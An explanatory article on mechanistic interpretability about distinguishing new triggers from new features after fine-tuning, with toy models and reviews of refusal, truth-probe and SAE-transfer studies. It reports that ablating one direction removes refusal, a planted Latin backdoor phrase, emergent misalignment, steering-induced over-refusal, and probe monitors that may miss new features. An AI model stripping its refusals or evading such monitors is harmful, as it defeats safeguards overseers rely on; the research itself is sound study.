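# How to tell whether fine-tuning gave an existing feature new triggers or created a new feature

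## What features and triggers are, and how fine-tuning changes a model

Fine-tuning is further training of a base model, a language model that has been trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of documents. Developers train the base model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations or worked solutions, to change how it behaves. The fine-tuned model often does things the base model did not. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computation produces its behaviour, have two broad explanations. The training may have built a new internal representation, or it may have made an existing one respond to inputs that did not activate it before.

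Take a request for instructions on making explosives. A base model may simply carry on the text, perhaps with another question of the same sort, while the chat model made from it replies that it can't help. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, measured the gap for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta: the base version refused 21% of harmful prompts and the fine-tuned Instruct version 98%. The 21% matters, because people often assume that base models never refuse. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, against 90% for their chat versions. (Commenters on the post wondered how pure these base models were, since some developers filter the pre-training text or mix instructions into it.)

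The chat model may have gained a new concept, or it may have learned to apply one it already had. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) raises the same two possibilities for the internal representation behind refusal. Safety fine-tuning might create that representation from scratch, or it might "hook into" one already in the base model. The model's visible refusals could be the same in both cases.

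### From input to output

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from them and adds the result back. A token's vector at any depth is therefore its starting value plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It carries the output of early layers to later ones but does no processing itself.

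A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between tokens: in "The city of Paris is in", a head can copy information about Paris to the final position, where the model has to predict the next word. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately, a division of labour that *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes in much the same way. For the vector $x_i$ at position $i$, one layer does this:

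$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \text{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Weights are the numbers that the model learns in training and then keeps fixed, and activations are the numbers it computes with them for a particular input.

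A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that stands for something and that later computation can use. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole list of activations $x$. The feature's activation measures how strongly this pattern is present. It is the dot product $\hat{r} \cdot x$, where $\hat{r}$ is a vector of length one along the direction, and is calculated by multiplying the matching entries of $\hat{r}$ and $x$ and adding up the products. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reviews, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this overlap causes interference between them.

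A feature's detector is the upstream computation that determines which inputs activate the feature. The feature's readout is the downstream computation that turns the activation into an effect on the output. A trigger is an input, or a property of an input, that activates the feature or sets off the behaviour.

A simplified MLP layer makes the links visible. Such a layer is a sum over neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j g(w_j \cdot x + b_j)\, v_j$$

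Neuron $j$ takes the dot product of the residual stream with $w_j$, adds a constant $b_j$, and applies a function $g$ that turns negative numbers into zero. It then adds $v_j$, scaled by the result, back to the stream. Suppose $v_j$ points along the refusal feature. The detector then includes $w_j$, $b_j$ and every earlier layer that shaped the neuron's input, and the readout is the later weights that respond to the direction $v_j$. If fine-tuning alters only $w_j$, different inputs activate refusal but its direction and readout stay the same, so the feature has new triggers. If fine-tuning turns $v_j$ towards a direction that carried no usable information before, and later layers come to depend on it, the model has a new feature. Real features usually depend on many neurons and heads at once, which makes this distinction much harder to see.

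### What fine-tuning does to the weights

During fine-tuning, a program shows the model an example, compares the model's predicted probabilities with the desired output, and adjusts the weights to make that output slightly more probable. It repeats this thousands of times or more. Any adjustment that reduces the error will do, whichever link of the chain it changes.

Full fine-tuning may adjust every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a cheaper alternative that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of the matrices:

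$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Here $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds 131,072, less than 1% as many.

When $r = 1$, the correction takes the dot product of the incoming vector with a single vector $a$ and adds that multiple of a single vector $b$ to the output. So $a$ determines what the adapter responds to, and $b$ determines what it adds. It therefore seems possible to tell a new trigger from a new feature by inspecting $b$. If $b$ matches the direction of an existing feature, fine-tuning would have given that feature a new trigger, and if the direction is unfamiliar, it would have created a new feature.

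The weights don't list which directions were features in the base model, so somebody has to run the model on inputs to find out. Elhage and colleagues point out that an early layer's influence on a later one depends on the product of the early layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights. Training can strengthen that connection from either end, by turning the early layer's output towards something the later layer already responds to, or by making the later layer respond to what the early layer was already adding. They also note that one could rotate every matrix that interacts with the residual stream, changing nearly all the weights, and leave the model's behaviour exactly as it was. Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a rotation, but the size of a weight change is still a poor guide to what changed in function.

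Outputs don't reliably show what changed inside a model either. Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal in Llama-3 8B Instruct in three ways: by deleting one direction from its activations, by subtracting a fixed vector at one layer, and by fine-tuning with a rank-16 LoRA adapter. The share of harmful requests the model refused fell from 95% to 1%, 1% and 0%, respectively. These refusal rates alone are not enough to tell which method was used.

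### Tools for looking inside

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. Du and colleagues built one for truth by running a model on true and false statements, recording the residual stream at one layer, and subtracting the average for false statements from the average for true ones. The dot product of a new activation with the resulting vector, passed through a logistic function, gives the probability that the statement is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a model that switches from English to French when its input contains a Latin phrase that its developers planted in the pre-training data. Probes trained on ordinary French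 and English classified the activations as English through most of the middle and late layers, but corrupting those activations stopped the switch.

A probe needs a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a separate network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of open SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, gives the general form as an encoder and a decoder:

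$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one dictionary vector, and the matching entry of $f(x)$ is the amount of that vector in the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training brings $\hat{x}$ closer to $x$, while $\sigma$ and a sparsity constraint keep most entries of $f(x)$ at zero. The dictionary entries are called latents to distinguish them from the features that the model itself may have. A latent is an estimate of a feature, and the estimate can be bad. The dictionaries are large. For example, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, used 65,536 latents and allowed 100 to be active at a time.

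The encoder determines when a latent fires, and the decoder determines what it writes. If all features were at right angles to one another, the same vector could do both jobs, but when features overlap, the best vector for each job can differ. Suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B the direction (0.6, 0.8). An encoder for A that used (1, 0) would give 0.6 when only B was active at strength 1. The vector (0.8, −0.6) is a better encoder because it gives zero for B and still responds to A, even though it points about 37 degrees away from A. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.57 between matching encoder and decoder vectors, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Those SAEs were trained on text embeddings rather than a residual stream, so the exact figure may not apply to residual-stream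 SAEs.

An SAE's encoder measures activations at one layer and is separate from the model's own detector, which is everything in the model upstream of that layer. Fine-tuning can therefore change the detector while the encoder stays the same. If the detector changes but the feature's direction doesn't, an old latent should start to fire on new inputs, which makes an SAE trained on the base model useful for the comparison.

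Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, $x' = x + r$, to see what effect the direction has. Arditi and colleagues obtained $r$ by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Adding it made chat models refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga can be dangerous, it said. Steering bypasses the detector, since the experimenter supplies the activation. A positive result is therefore evidence about the readout, not about which inputs would activate the feature without steering.

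Ablation removes a direction instead:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot x)$$

This subtracts the part of the activation that lies along $\hat{r}$. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on that direction, at least for the kind of inputs tested. Arditi and colleagues examined 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each one, ablating a single direction at every layer and token position sharply reduced refusal of harmful requests.

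Activation patching tests where in the network the relevant information sits. It takes three runs. Du and colleagues ran a model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and saved its activations. They then ran it on a false one that differed only in the city, Seattle for Paris. On the third run they repeated the false statement but replaced one activation, at one layer and one token, with the saved one. If the answer moves from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that location carries information the answer depends on. Kulumba and colleagues express the result of such tests as a percentage recovery:

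$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100$$

where $M$ is any measure of preference for one output over another, "clean" is the run that supplies the saved activation, and "corrupt" is the run that receives it. Zero means that the patch did nothing, and 100 that it restored the clean behaviour completely.

### Why the answer matters

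Suppose a developer has built a monitor on the base model, such as a probe that raises an alarm when a certain feature is active. If fine-tuning has only given the feature new triggers, the monitor should still work and will also detect the feature on the new inputs. If the new behaviour depends on a new feature, the monitor may not raise an alarm when the behaviour occurs.

Du and colleagues found that truth probes transferred well from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to the Instruct version, but the base model's refusal direction did not. On all six datasets, truth probes trained on the base model classified the Instruct model's activations with accuracies within four percentage points of those of probes trained on the Instruct model itself. Adding the base model's refusal direction to the Instruct model's activations on harmless prompts produced refusals 8% of the time, compared with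 100% for the Instruct model's own direction. The refusal result comes from a steering test, so it is only indirect evidence about monitors, because a direction that steers a model poorly can still be a decent detector.

The answer also changes what an auditor should look for. Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly shifts when existing features activate, and they recommend tracking that drift alongside the search for new features. Their causal evidence comes from refusal in one small model, Gemma 2 2B, so it is weak support for a general rule. If an existing feature has new triggers, an auditor can look for inputs that newly activate features already known from the base model. A new feature may be missing from the base model's dictionary, in which case the auditor needs a dictionary trained on the fine-tuned model, or a crosscoder, which is a dictionary trained on both models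 at once. *Gemma Scope 2* already provides SAE dictionaries for every layer of both the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, at five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

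## Four changes that produce the same new behaviour

A toy model is enough to show how different changes inside a network can lead to the same output. Its residual stream has four coordinates. The first two describe the input: $x_1$ is 1 when an old cue is present, $x_2$ is 1 when a new cue is present, and each is 0 otherwise. The third, $x_3$, is an existing feature, which could be refusal, and $x_4$ is unused. In the base model, one unit responds to the old cue and writes its result to $x_3$, and the readout doubles it:

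$$h = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.5), \qquad x_3 = h, \qquad y = 2x_3$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The old cue gives $h = 0.5$ and an output of $y = 1$, while the new cue on its own gives $h = 0$ and $y = 0$. Suppose the model also outputs $y = 1$ on the new cue after fine-tuning. At least four changes could cause this.

A new trigger changes only the detector. In the toy model the unit becomes $h = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5)$, so the new cue gives $x_3 = 0.5$ and $y = 1$.

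A new feature uses a direction that previously carried no usable information. Here a second unit, $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5)$, writes to the unused coordinate $x_4$, and the readout becomes $y = 2x_3 + 2x_4$. The new cue leaves $x_3$ at 0 but sets $x_4$ to 0.5, which again gives $y = 1$. This change requires both a new detector and a new readout.

Fine-tuning can also leave every activation unchanged and change only the readout, to $y = 2x_3 + x_2$. The new cue then gives $y = 0 + 1 = 1$. This is a new effect, meaning that an old feature, active on the same inputs as before, now influences the output differently. Here the old feature is $x_2$, the model's representation of the new cue, which previously had no influence on $y$. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes this case with a mathematical model that keeps the encoder $\phi(x)$ fixed and trains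 only the matrix $W$ in $f(x) = W\phi(x)$, so anything learned must be a new effect.

A constant shift raises an existing feature on nearly all inputs, without a selective trigger. If the unit becomes $h = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + 0.5)$, the new cue gives $x_3 = 0.5$ and $y = 1$, but an input with neither cue gives the same values. The old cue now gives $y = 3$.

Someone who only looks at outputs could spot the constant shift by trying neutral inputs. The other three changes give identical outputs on the old cue, the new cue and neutral inputs. When both cues are present, the new trigger gives $y = 3$, while the new feature and the new effect give $y = 2$, but this difference depends on the numbers chosen for the example. A detector that levelled off at 0.5 would give $y = 1$.

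### What each change predicts

The internal differences are easier to see. All values of $y$ in this table are for the new cue.

| Change | $x_3$ on the new cue | $x_3$ on a neutral input | $y$ after ablating $x_3$ | $y$ from the base readout on fine-tuned activations | $y$ from the fine-tuned readout on base activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New trigger | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New feature | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
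| New effect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Constant shift | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first two columns require only running the model and measuring $x_3$. The third requires an ablation. The last two use cross-model activation patching, which inserts one model's activations into the other on the same input. The patch is applied after the detector and before the readout.

The new feature and the new effect match in the first four columns, so they are easy to confuse. We can tell them apart by checking whether the direction now responsible for the output was already active in the base model. The new feature's direction, $x_4$, is 0 on every input in the base model, whereas the new effect's direction, $x_2$, is already 1 on the new cue. Ablation can find the responsible direction, but it has to be done after the detector. Setting $x_2$ to 0 before the detector would also stop the new trigger and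 the new feature, since both detectors depend on it. The final column avoids this problem because it doesn't require knowing the direction.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, ran the same kind of crossed comparison on real models. Each run combined early-layer activations $U$ from the base model $B$ or its fine-tuned descendant $D$ with late layers $L$ from either one. $Y$ is the difference in logits, the scores before they become probabilities, between the token the fine-tuned model prefers and the token the base model prefers. For released models, Zhou measured it at the first point where the two disagree:

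$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B)$$

$$\Delta_D = Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B), \qquad C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B$$

$\Delta_B$ is the effect of swapping in the fine-tuned late layers when the early activations come from the base model, and $\Delta_D$ is the effect of the same swap when they come from the fine-tuned model. In the toy model, $\Delta_B$ is 1 for the new effect and 0 for the other three changes, while $C$ is 1 for the new feature and 0 for the other three. The new trigger and the constant shift give 0 on both because neither needs a change to the base readout.

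Among the descendants of Llama-3.1-8B that Zhou tested, OpenMath2, a mathematics fine-tune, comes closest to the new effect. On mathematical prompts, its late layers moved the logit difference by 3.43 on the base model's activations and by 3.28 on OpenMath2's own. So the late layers could have their effect without any of the changes in the layers below, although this doesn't identify which old direction they respond to. With general instruction tuning, by contrast, the fine-tuned late layers added 0.76 logits on base activations and 2.44 on fine-tuned ones, averaged over five pairs of models.

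In such hybrids, one model's late layers may process the other's activations incorrectly because fine-tuning rotated the activation space. Zhou fitted a rotation to align the two spaces, and the average interaction barely changed, from 1.609 to 1.615.

### Constant shifts in practice

A LoRA adapter can produce either a new trigger or a constant shift. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) contrasts a fixed steering vector with an adapter, whose contribution can differ from token to token. A rank-1 adapter adds only one direction, so *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes it as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input. If the direction is an existing feature and the weight is large only on the new cue, the adapter has added a new trigger. If the weight is about the same everywhere,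 it has added a constant shift.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found adapters that behaved much like constant shifts. They used a rank-64 adapter on a single layer to fine-tune Gemma 3 12B on several tasks, including choosing consistently risky or consistently safe options. They compared the vectors the adapter added on 20 tokens from a training example with those it added on 20 tokens from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs had a cosine similarity with an absolute value close to 1.

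That result alone doesn't establish a constant shift. Cosine similarity ignores length and the absolute value hides the sign, so the adapter's shift could have varied in size or even reversed direction between tokens. The better evidence is that when Wang and colleagues replaced the adapters with fixed vectors trained from scratch, the vectors did at least as well on the tests of generalisation, except in the backdoor task. For some tasks they added the vector only at particular tokens, so "constant" there means the same shift at each chosen position.

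### An order for the tests

The table suggests an order that starts with simple measurements and leaves the hardest claim until last.

1. Choose a layer and an old feature that might explain the behaviour. Collect inputs that already activated it, inputs that show the new behaviour, and neutral inputs. Run both models on exactly the same text.
2. Measure the feature on the inputs that show the new behaviour. If it is higher in the fine-tuned model than in the base model, go to step 3. If it isn't, this feature has no new trigger at this layer, so go to step 5.
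3. Measure it on the neutral inputs. A similar rise supports a constant shift, and little or no rise supports a new trigger.
4. Ablate the feature in the fine-tuned model, and separately pass the fine-tuned activations to the base readout. If ablation removes the behaviour and the base readout produces it, the verdict from step 3 stands. If the behaviour survives ablation, something else can produce it, so continue to step 5. If ablation removes it but the base readout produces little of it, the readout has changed too.
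5. Pass the base activations to the fine-tuned readout. If the behaviour appears, this supports a new effect. Find the direction the readout now depends on and confirm that it was active in the base model on these inputs.
6. If the behaviour doesn't appear, find the direction responsible in the fine-tuned model and look for it in the base model on a wide range of inputs. The verdict is a new feature only if the direction carried no usable information there.

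The new feature comes last because it is a claim that the feature was absent before fine-tuning. Ablating $x_3$ rules out only $x_3$, and a real model has thousands of other old features that could be responsible.

### Mixed cases

Real fine-tuning will often change both the detector and the readout. Suppose the new detector is $h = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + 0.75x_2 - 0.5)$. The new cue raises $x_3$ only to 0.25, and the old readout would give $y = 0.5$. Fine-tuning could make up the difference in two ways.

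Fine-tuning could strengthen the readout to $y = 4x_3$. Ablating $x_3$ then gives 0, the base readout on fine-tuned activations gives 0.5, and the fine-tuned readout on base activations gives 0. Zhou's interaction $C$ is 0.5 even though the model has no new direction, so a positive interaction does not prove that there is a new feature.

Alternatively, the readout could become $y = 2x_3 + 0.5x_2$. Ablating $x_3$ now leaves $y$ at 0.5, both cross-model tests give 0.5, and $C$ is 0. Half of the behaviour comes from a new trigger and half from a new effect, so reporting only one would be misleading.

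The table is least helpful when fine-tuning connects the new cue to an old feature and also gives that feature a new readout, so that it influences this output for the first time. Patching then gives the same results as it would for a new feature. You can distinguish the two cases only with step 6, by finding that the base model already uses the direction on some other kind of input.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) found several kinds of mixture in fine-tunes of three models with up to 8 billion parameters. A transformer stores vectors called keys and values for each token it has processed, and its attention layers use them when processing later tokens. Loos and Eberle swapped this store, the KV cache, between the original model and its LoRA fine-tuned version, in both directions. They tested whether the fine-tuned cache was enough to produce the behaviour in the original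 model, and whether the fine-tuned model still showed the behaviour when using the original cache.

The fine-tuned cache was generally enough to make the original model show habits such as always replying in German, and the fine-tuned model needed that cache to show them. Much the same was true of harmful tendencies. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, one model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never did so on its own, but reached 4.8% when it used the fine-tuned cache throughout. This fits a new trigger or a constant shift, because the original weights could already turn the altered activations into the behaviour. Skills such as extracting records in JSON format mostly did not transfer to the original model, and the fine-tuned model mostly kept them without its own cache. That looks more like a new effect, but the match is loose because swapping the cache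 separates earlier tokens from later ones, not earlier layers from later ones. The fine-tuned model therefore still runs its own detectors on each token it generates.

Step-by-step reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B was a different kind of mixture, because the cache and the weights could each produce it alone. The original model already did some step-by-step reasoning. This redundancy can make an ablation test misleading, since removing one route leaves the other working. The habits also became more redundant in other runs with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, so a conclusion about a light LoRA fine-tune may not hold for a heavier one.

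A feature may also gain no new triggers but respond more strongly to its old ones. If the detector becomes $h = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.5)$, the old cue gives $y = 2$ and the new cue still gives 0. This can easily look like a new trigger when the behaviour has a threshold. For example, if the model refuses only when $y$ reaches 1, a weak version of the old cue, $x_1 = 0.75$, gave $y = 0.5$ in the base model but now gives $y = 1$, so the model refuses a prompt it used to answer. Plotting the feature's activation after fine-tuning against its activation before, with one point per input, helps distinguish these changes. A stronger response multiplies the old values, a constant shift adds about the same amount to all of them, and a new trigger raises points that were at zero. Zhou cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on mathematics strengthened the base model's existing mechanism for entity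 tracking (following which object is where).

### Why the verdict depends on the layer

The toy model starts with a coordinate for the new cue, which is generous. Suppose the cue is a phrase of three ordinary words that the base model never treated as a unit. Fine-tuning might create a direction at layer 5 that is active only when all three words appear together, and a later layer might use it to activate the old refusal direction at layer 15. At layer 5 the model has a new feature, and at layer 15 an old feature has a new trigger. Both statements are correct. If an experimenter patched the fine-tuned activations into the base model at layer 5, nothing would happen, because the base model's next layers don't respond to the new direction. The same patch at layer 15 would produce a refusal. (Whether the layer-5 direction should count as a new feature of the model, or just as part of refusal's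 detector, is partly a matter of definition.)

Zhou's controlled experiment comes close to this situation. It used pairs of LoRA fine-tunes that learned exactly the same responses (a plain answer, JSON, XML or the answer spelled backwards), but one received the request in ordinary words and the other as a made-up code such as DAX. Learning the code instead of the familiar instruction raised $C$ by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and by 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the difference was positive in all six pairs of runs. Zhou suggests this is because the base model's early layers can already represent a familiar instruction, while the fine-tuned early layers have to learn to interpret the code. That is plausible, but $C$ doesn't identify directions, and $C$ itself was still negative in two of the three Llama runs with codes. The experiment supports a change in how early and late layers divide the work,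 but it doesn't show whether the early layers gained a new feature.

The verdict changes between layers of one real model in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026). Laubrock asked models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, and scored the answers with $d'$, which measures how well they separate true statements from false ones. Zero is chance, and a negative score means the model tends to rank false statements as truer. The base version of Apertus 1.5 8B scored −0.87. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, raised this to 4.15, the maximum for that test.

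Laubrock then built hybrids of the two models. The score stayed at 4.15 when the first 8 of 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned readout therefore works on base activations at layer 8, which points to a new effect. The score fell to −0.94 when the first 16 layers came from the base model. When the base model received the fine-tuned activations at layer 16, only at the tokens after the statement, it scored 4.15. At that depth the old readout is good enough and the activations have changed, which is the pattern of a new trigger. Both tests used the same two models and differed only in the position of the cut. A constant shift is an unlikely explanation, since adding the same amount to every statement's score would leave their order unchanged.

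The amount of improvement transferred also depends on which tokens receive the fine-tuned activations. In OLMo 2 7B, inserting them at the statement's own tokens transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12, 33% at layer 16 and none from layer 20 onward. By layer 16, the tokens after the statement carried nearly all of the improvement. In Apertus, the statement's tokens never transferred more than 23%. These percentages are rough because a hybrid can score outside the range of its two parents. On a task about recognising AI-written text, one Apertus hybrid scored −0.50 when its parents scored 0.43 and −0.04.

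Anyone claiming that fine-tuning gave a feature a new trigger has to specify a layer, a direction and a set of inputs, and preferably a token position. For example, a complete claim might be that the base model's refusal direction is now active at layer 15 on the last token of prompts containing a certain phrase.

The choice of direction can change the verdict even at a fixed layer. At two thirds of the network's depth, a probe that Laubrock trained on negated statements separated true from false perfectly in the Apertus base model, although the model's answers didn't. By that measure, the base model already represented truth, and fine-tuning gave that feature a new effect. A probe trained on simple affirmative statements got the negated ones backwards in the base model, with a $d'$ of −1.43. It seems to have picked up whether the city and the country belong together, ignoring the "not".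 After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe scored 3.05, which looks more like an old truth direction responding correctly to new inputs. But Laubrock retrained this probe for each version of the model, so the two scores don't come from exactly the same direction.

The result also depends on the inputs. When Zhou continued training Llama-3.1-8B on biomedical text, the interaction was 0.283 on biomedical prompts but 0.018 on a general set. Anyone who tested only the general prompts would have concluded that the late layers didn't depend on changes below them. The choice of layer matters in the same way for causal tests. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) ablated selected latents in the model that a Latin backdoor phrase switches to French. Ablating those at layer 15 cut the rate of French from 82% to 3%, but after ablating those at layer 31 the rate was slightly higher,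 at 77% compared with 71% before.

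## Checking whether the feature was already in the base model

Whether a feature is new or has only gained new triggers depends on whether its direction already carried usable information in the base model. Researchers can start by identifying the responsible direction in the fine-tuned model, because the behaviour occurs there. They can then look for that direction in the base model with a probe and with an SAE trained on the base model, and compare the two models' activations on the same tokens. Finally, they can add the direction to the base model to see whether its later layers respond.

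Researchers have tried most of these steps on refusal, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the refusal direction already exists in base models, while Du and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning changes it.

### Fixing the direction

The usual estimate of the refusal direction is the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, at one layer and one token position. This estimate is $r_F$ in the fine-tuned model and $r_B$ in the base model.

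A feature's estimated direction depends partly on which prompts are sampled. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) checked this for refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B by re-estimating each direction on resampled data. The cosine similarities between estimates mostly stayed above 0.9, but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in the early-to-middle layers of the fine-tuned Qwen3 models. If two estimates from the same model have a cosine similarity of only 0.75, a similarity of 0.7 between the base and fine-tuned directions is not evidence that fine-tuning changed the direction.

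Both models also have to get the same text. Galichin and colleagues measured the chat model at the last token of its chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. They measured the base model at a line break after the plain instruction, so any difference between the two measurements mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of the template. Running both models on both formats would separate the two effects. The base model may handle the template badly, but the change in its measurement between formats shows how much the template alone accounts for.

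### Reading the direction in the base model

The simplest check is to measure $r_F$, unchanged, in the base model. Arditi and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between base-model activations and the chat model's refusal direction, and found high values on harmful prompts and low values on harmless ones, much as in the chat models. Du and colleagues instead estimated a separate direction in the base model and found that it had very low cosine similarity with the fine-tuned model's direction.

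Both results can be true. Suppose we estimate the two directions at the same layer and position, from the same prompts. Then

$$\cos(r_B, r_F) = \frac{\hat r_F \cdot \mu_B(\text{harmful}) - \hat r_F \cdot \mu_B(\text{harmless})}{\lVert r_B \rVert}$$

where $\mu_B$ is the base model's average activation and $\hat r_F$ is $r_F$ scaled to length one. The numerator is the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the chat model's direction, which is close to what Arditi and colleagues plotted. The denominator is the whole difference between the two kinds of prompt in the base model.

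If that whole difference has length 10 and the gap along $\hat r_F$ is 1, the cosine is only 0.1. But if individual prompts vary along $\hat r_F$ with a standard deviation of 0.2, the gap is five standard deviations and the direction separates the two groups almost perfectly. The refusal direction can therefore carry clear information in the base model and still be a small part of what distinguishes harmful prompts there. Two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so even 0.1 is well above chance. Du and colleagues also picked the most effective layer and token position for each direction, which could have lowered the cosine further if these differed between the models.

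Truth is a good positive control because the same method gave very similar truth directions in the base and fine-tuned models. Du and colleagues tried to flip the Instruct model's answers about cities by adding a truth direction. On a scale where 1 is a complete flip, the base model's direction scored 0.90 and the Instruct model's own scored 0.88. The two directions' scores differed by at most 0.04 on each of the six datasets. So the method can find a preserved direction when there is one, and the low cosine for refusal isn't just a failure to detect it.

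If $r_F$ doesn't separate the examples in the base model, the next step is to train a new probe there. If the new probe works, the base model has the information, but along another direction. Fine-tuning may have moved the feature, or the probe may have found a different feature correlated with it. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fits an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) from one model's residual stream to another's and uses it to transfer features. The same method could correct for a direction that moved. The map is best fitted on general text, because a flexible map fitted on refusals might create the match it is supposed to test.

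A probe can succeed on a base model that has nothing like refusal, because harmful and harmless requests also differ in vocabulary, topic and tone, and the model could be tracking any of these. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses a stricter test. It trains a probe to separate one type of refusal from matched controls, then applies the probe to the other type. In the middle and late layers, probes trained on safety refusals transferred better to knowledge refusals than probes trained on knowledge refusals did to safety refusals. The base models in all three families already had this asymmetry, and fine-tuning left it largely intact. This suggests a structure that predates fine-tuning and isn't only about harmful words, although it doesn't show that the base models used this information.

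### Applying the base model's dictionary

An SAE trained on the base model helps with the search only if it also works on the fine-tuned model. In an early test, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (*SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, 2024) replaced the middle-layer activations of Mistral-7B-Instruct with an SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. The SAE trained on the base model did almost as well as one trained on the chat model, though it used more latents per token. The results were similar for Qwen 1.5 0.5B.

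SAEs trained on the base model did not transfer well to the chat version of Gemma v1 2B, whose weights differed unusually widely from the base model's. The transferred SAEs also failed on activations with extreme norms, mostly at the start-of-text token and line breaks. These were under 1% of tokens, but Kissane and colleagues had to exclude them from most of their tests. Training the Mistral SAE on another 5 million tokens of chat activations repaired it, compared with 800 million tokens to train one from scratch.

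They took the success as evidence that the residual streams of base and chat models are often very similar. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project on two other fine-tunes, is consistent with this. For a mathematics version of Mistral-7B, the average cosine similarity between base and fine-tuned activations was 0.965, and the SAE transferred reasonably well. For a Python-coding version of Gemma 2B, the similarity was 0.669, and the SAE performed much worse. Larger projects have since relied on this kind of transfer. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) took an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's base model, and applied it to fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o.

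However, good average reconstruction is poor evidence against a new feature. If a new feature is active on one token in a thousand and accounts for 10% of the activation's squared length on those tokens, an SAE that missed it entirely would lose only 0.01% of the total squared length.

### What *Feature Drift* measured

Galichin and colleagues argue that SAEs transfer only partly because the activations are similar. They think the old dictionary remains adequate because fine-tuning mostly changes when its latents fire, a change they call feature drift.

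Galichin and colleagues studied six pairs of base and chat models, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For each base model, they trained SAEs with 65,536 latents at three depths on 2 billion tokens of ordinary text. They then measured the share of variance that the SAEs' reconstructions failed to explain. Switching from ordinary text to chat data while keeping the base model raised this share by about 5%. Switching to the chat model on the same data added another 2–3%. Unfamiliar text therefore accounted for more of the increase than fine-tuning did. The Qwen SAEs showed very little increase at either step, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pre-training data.

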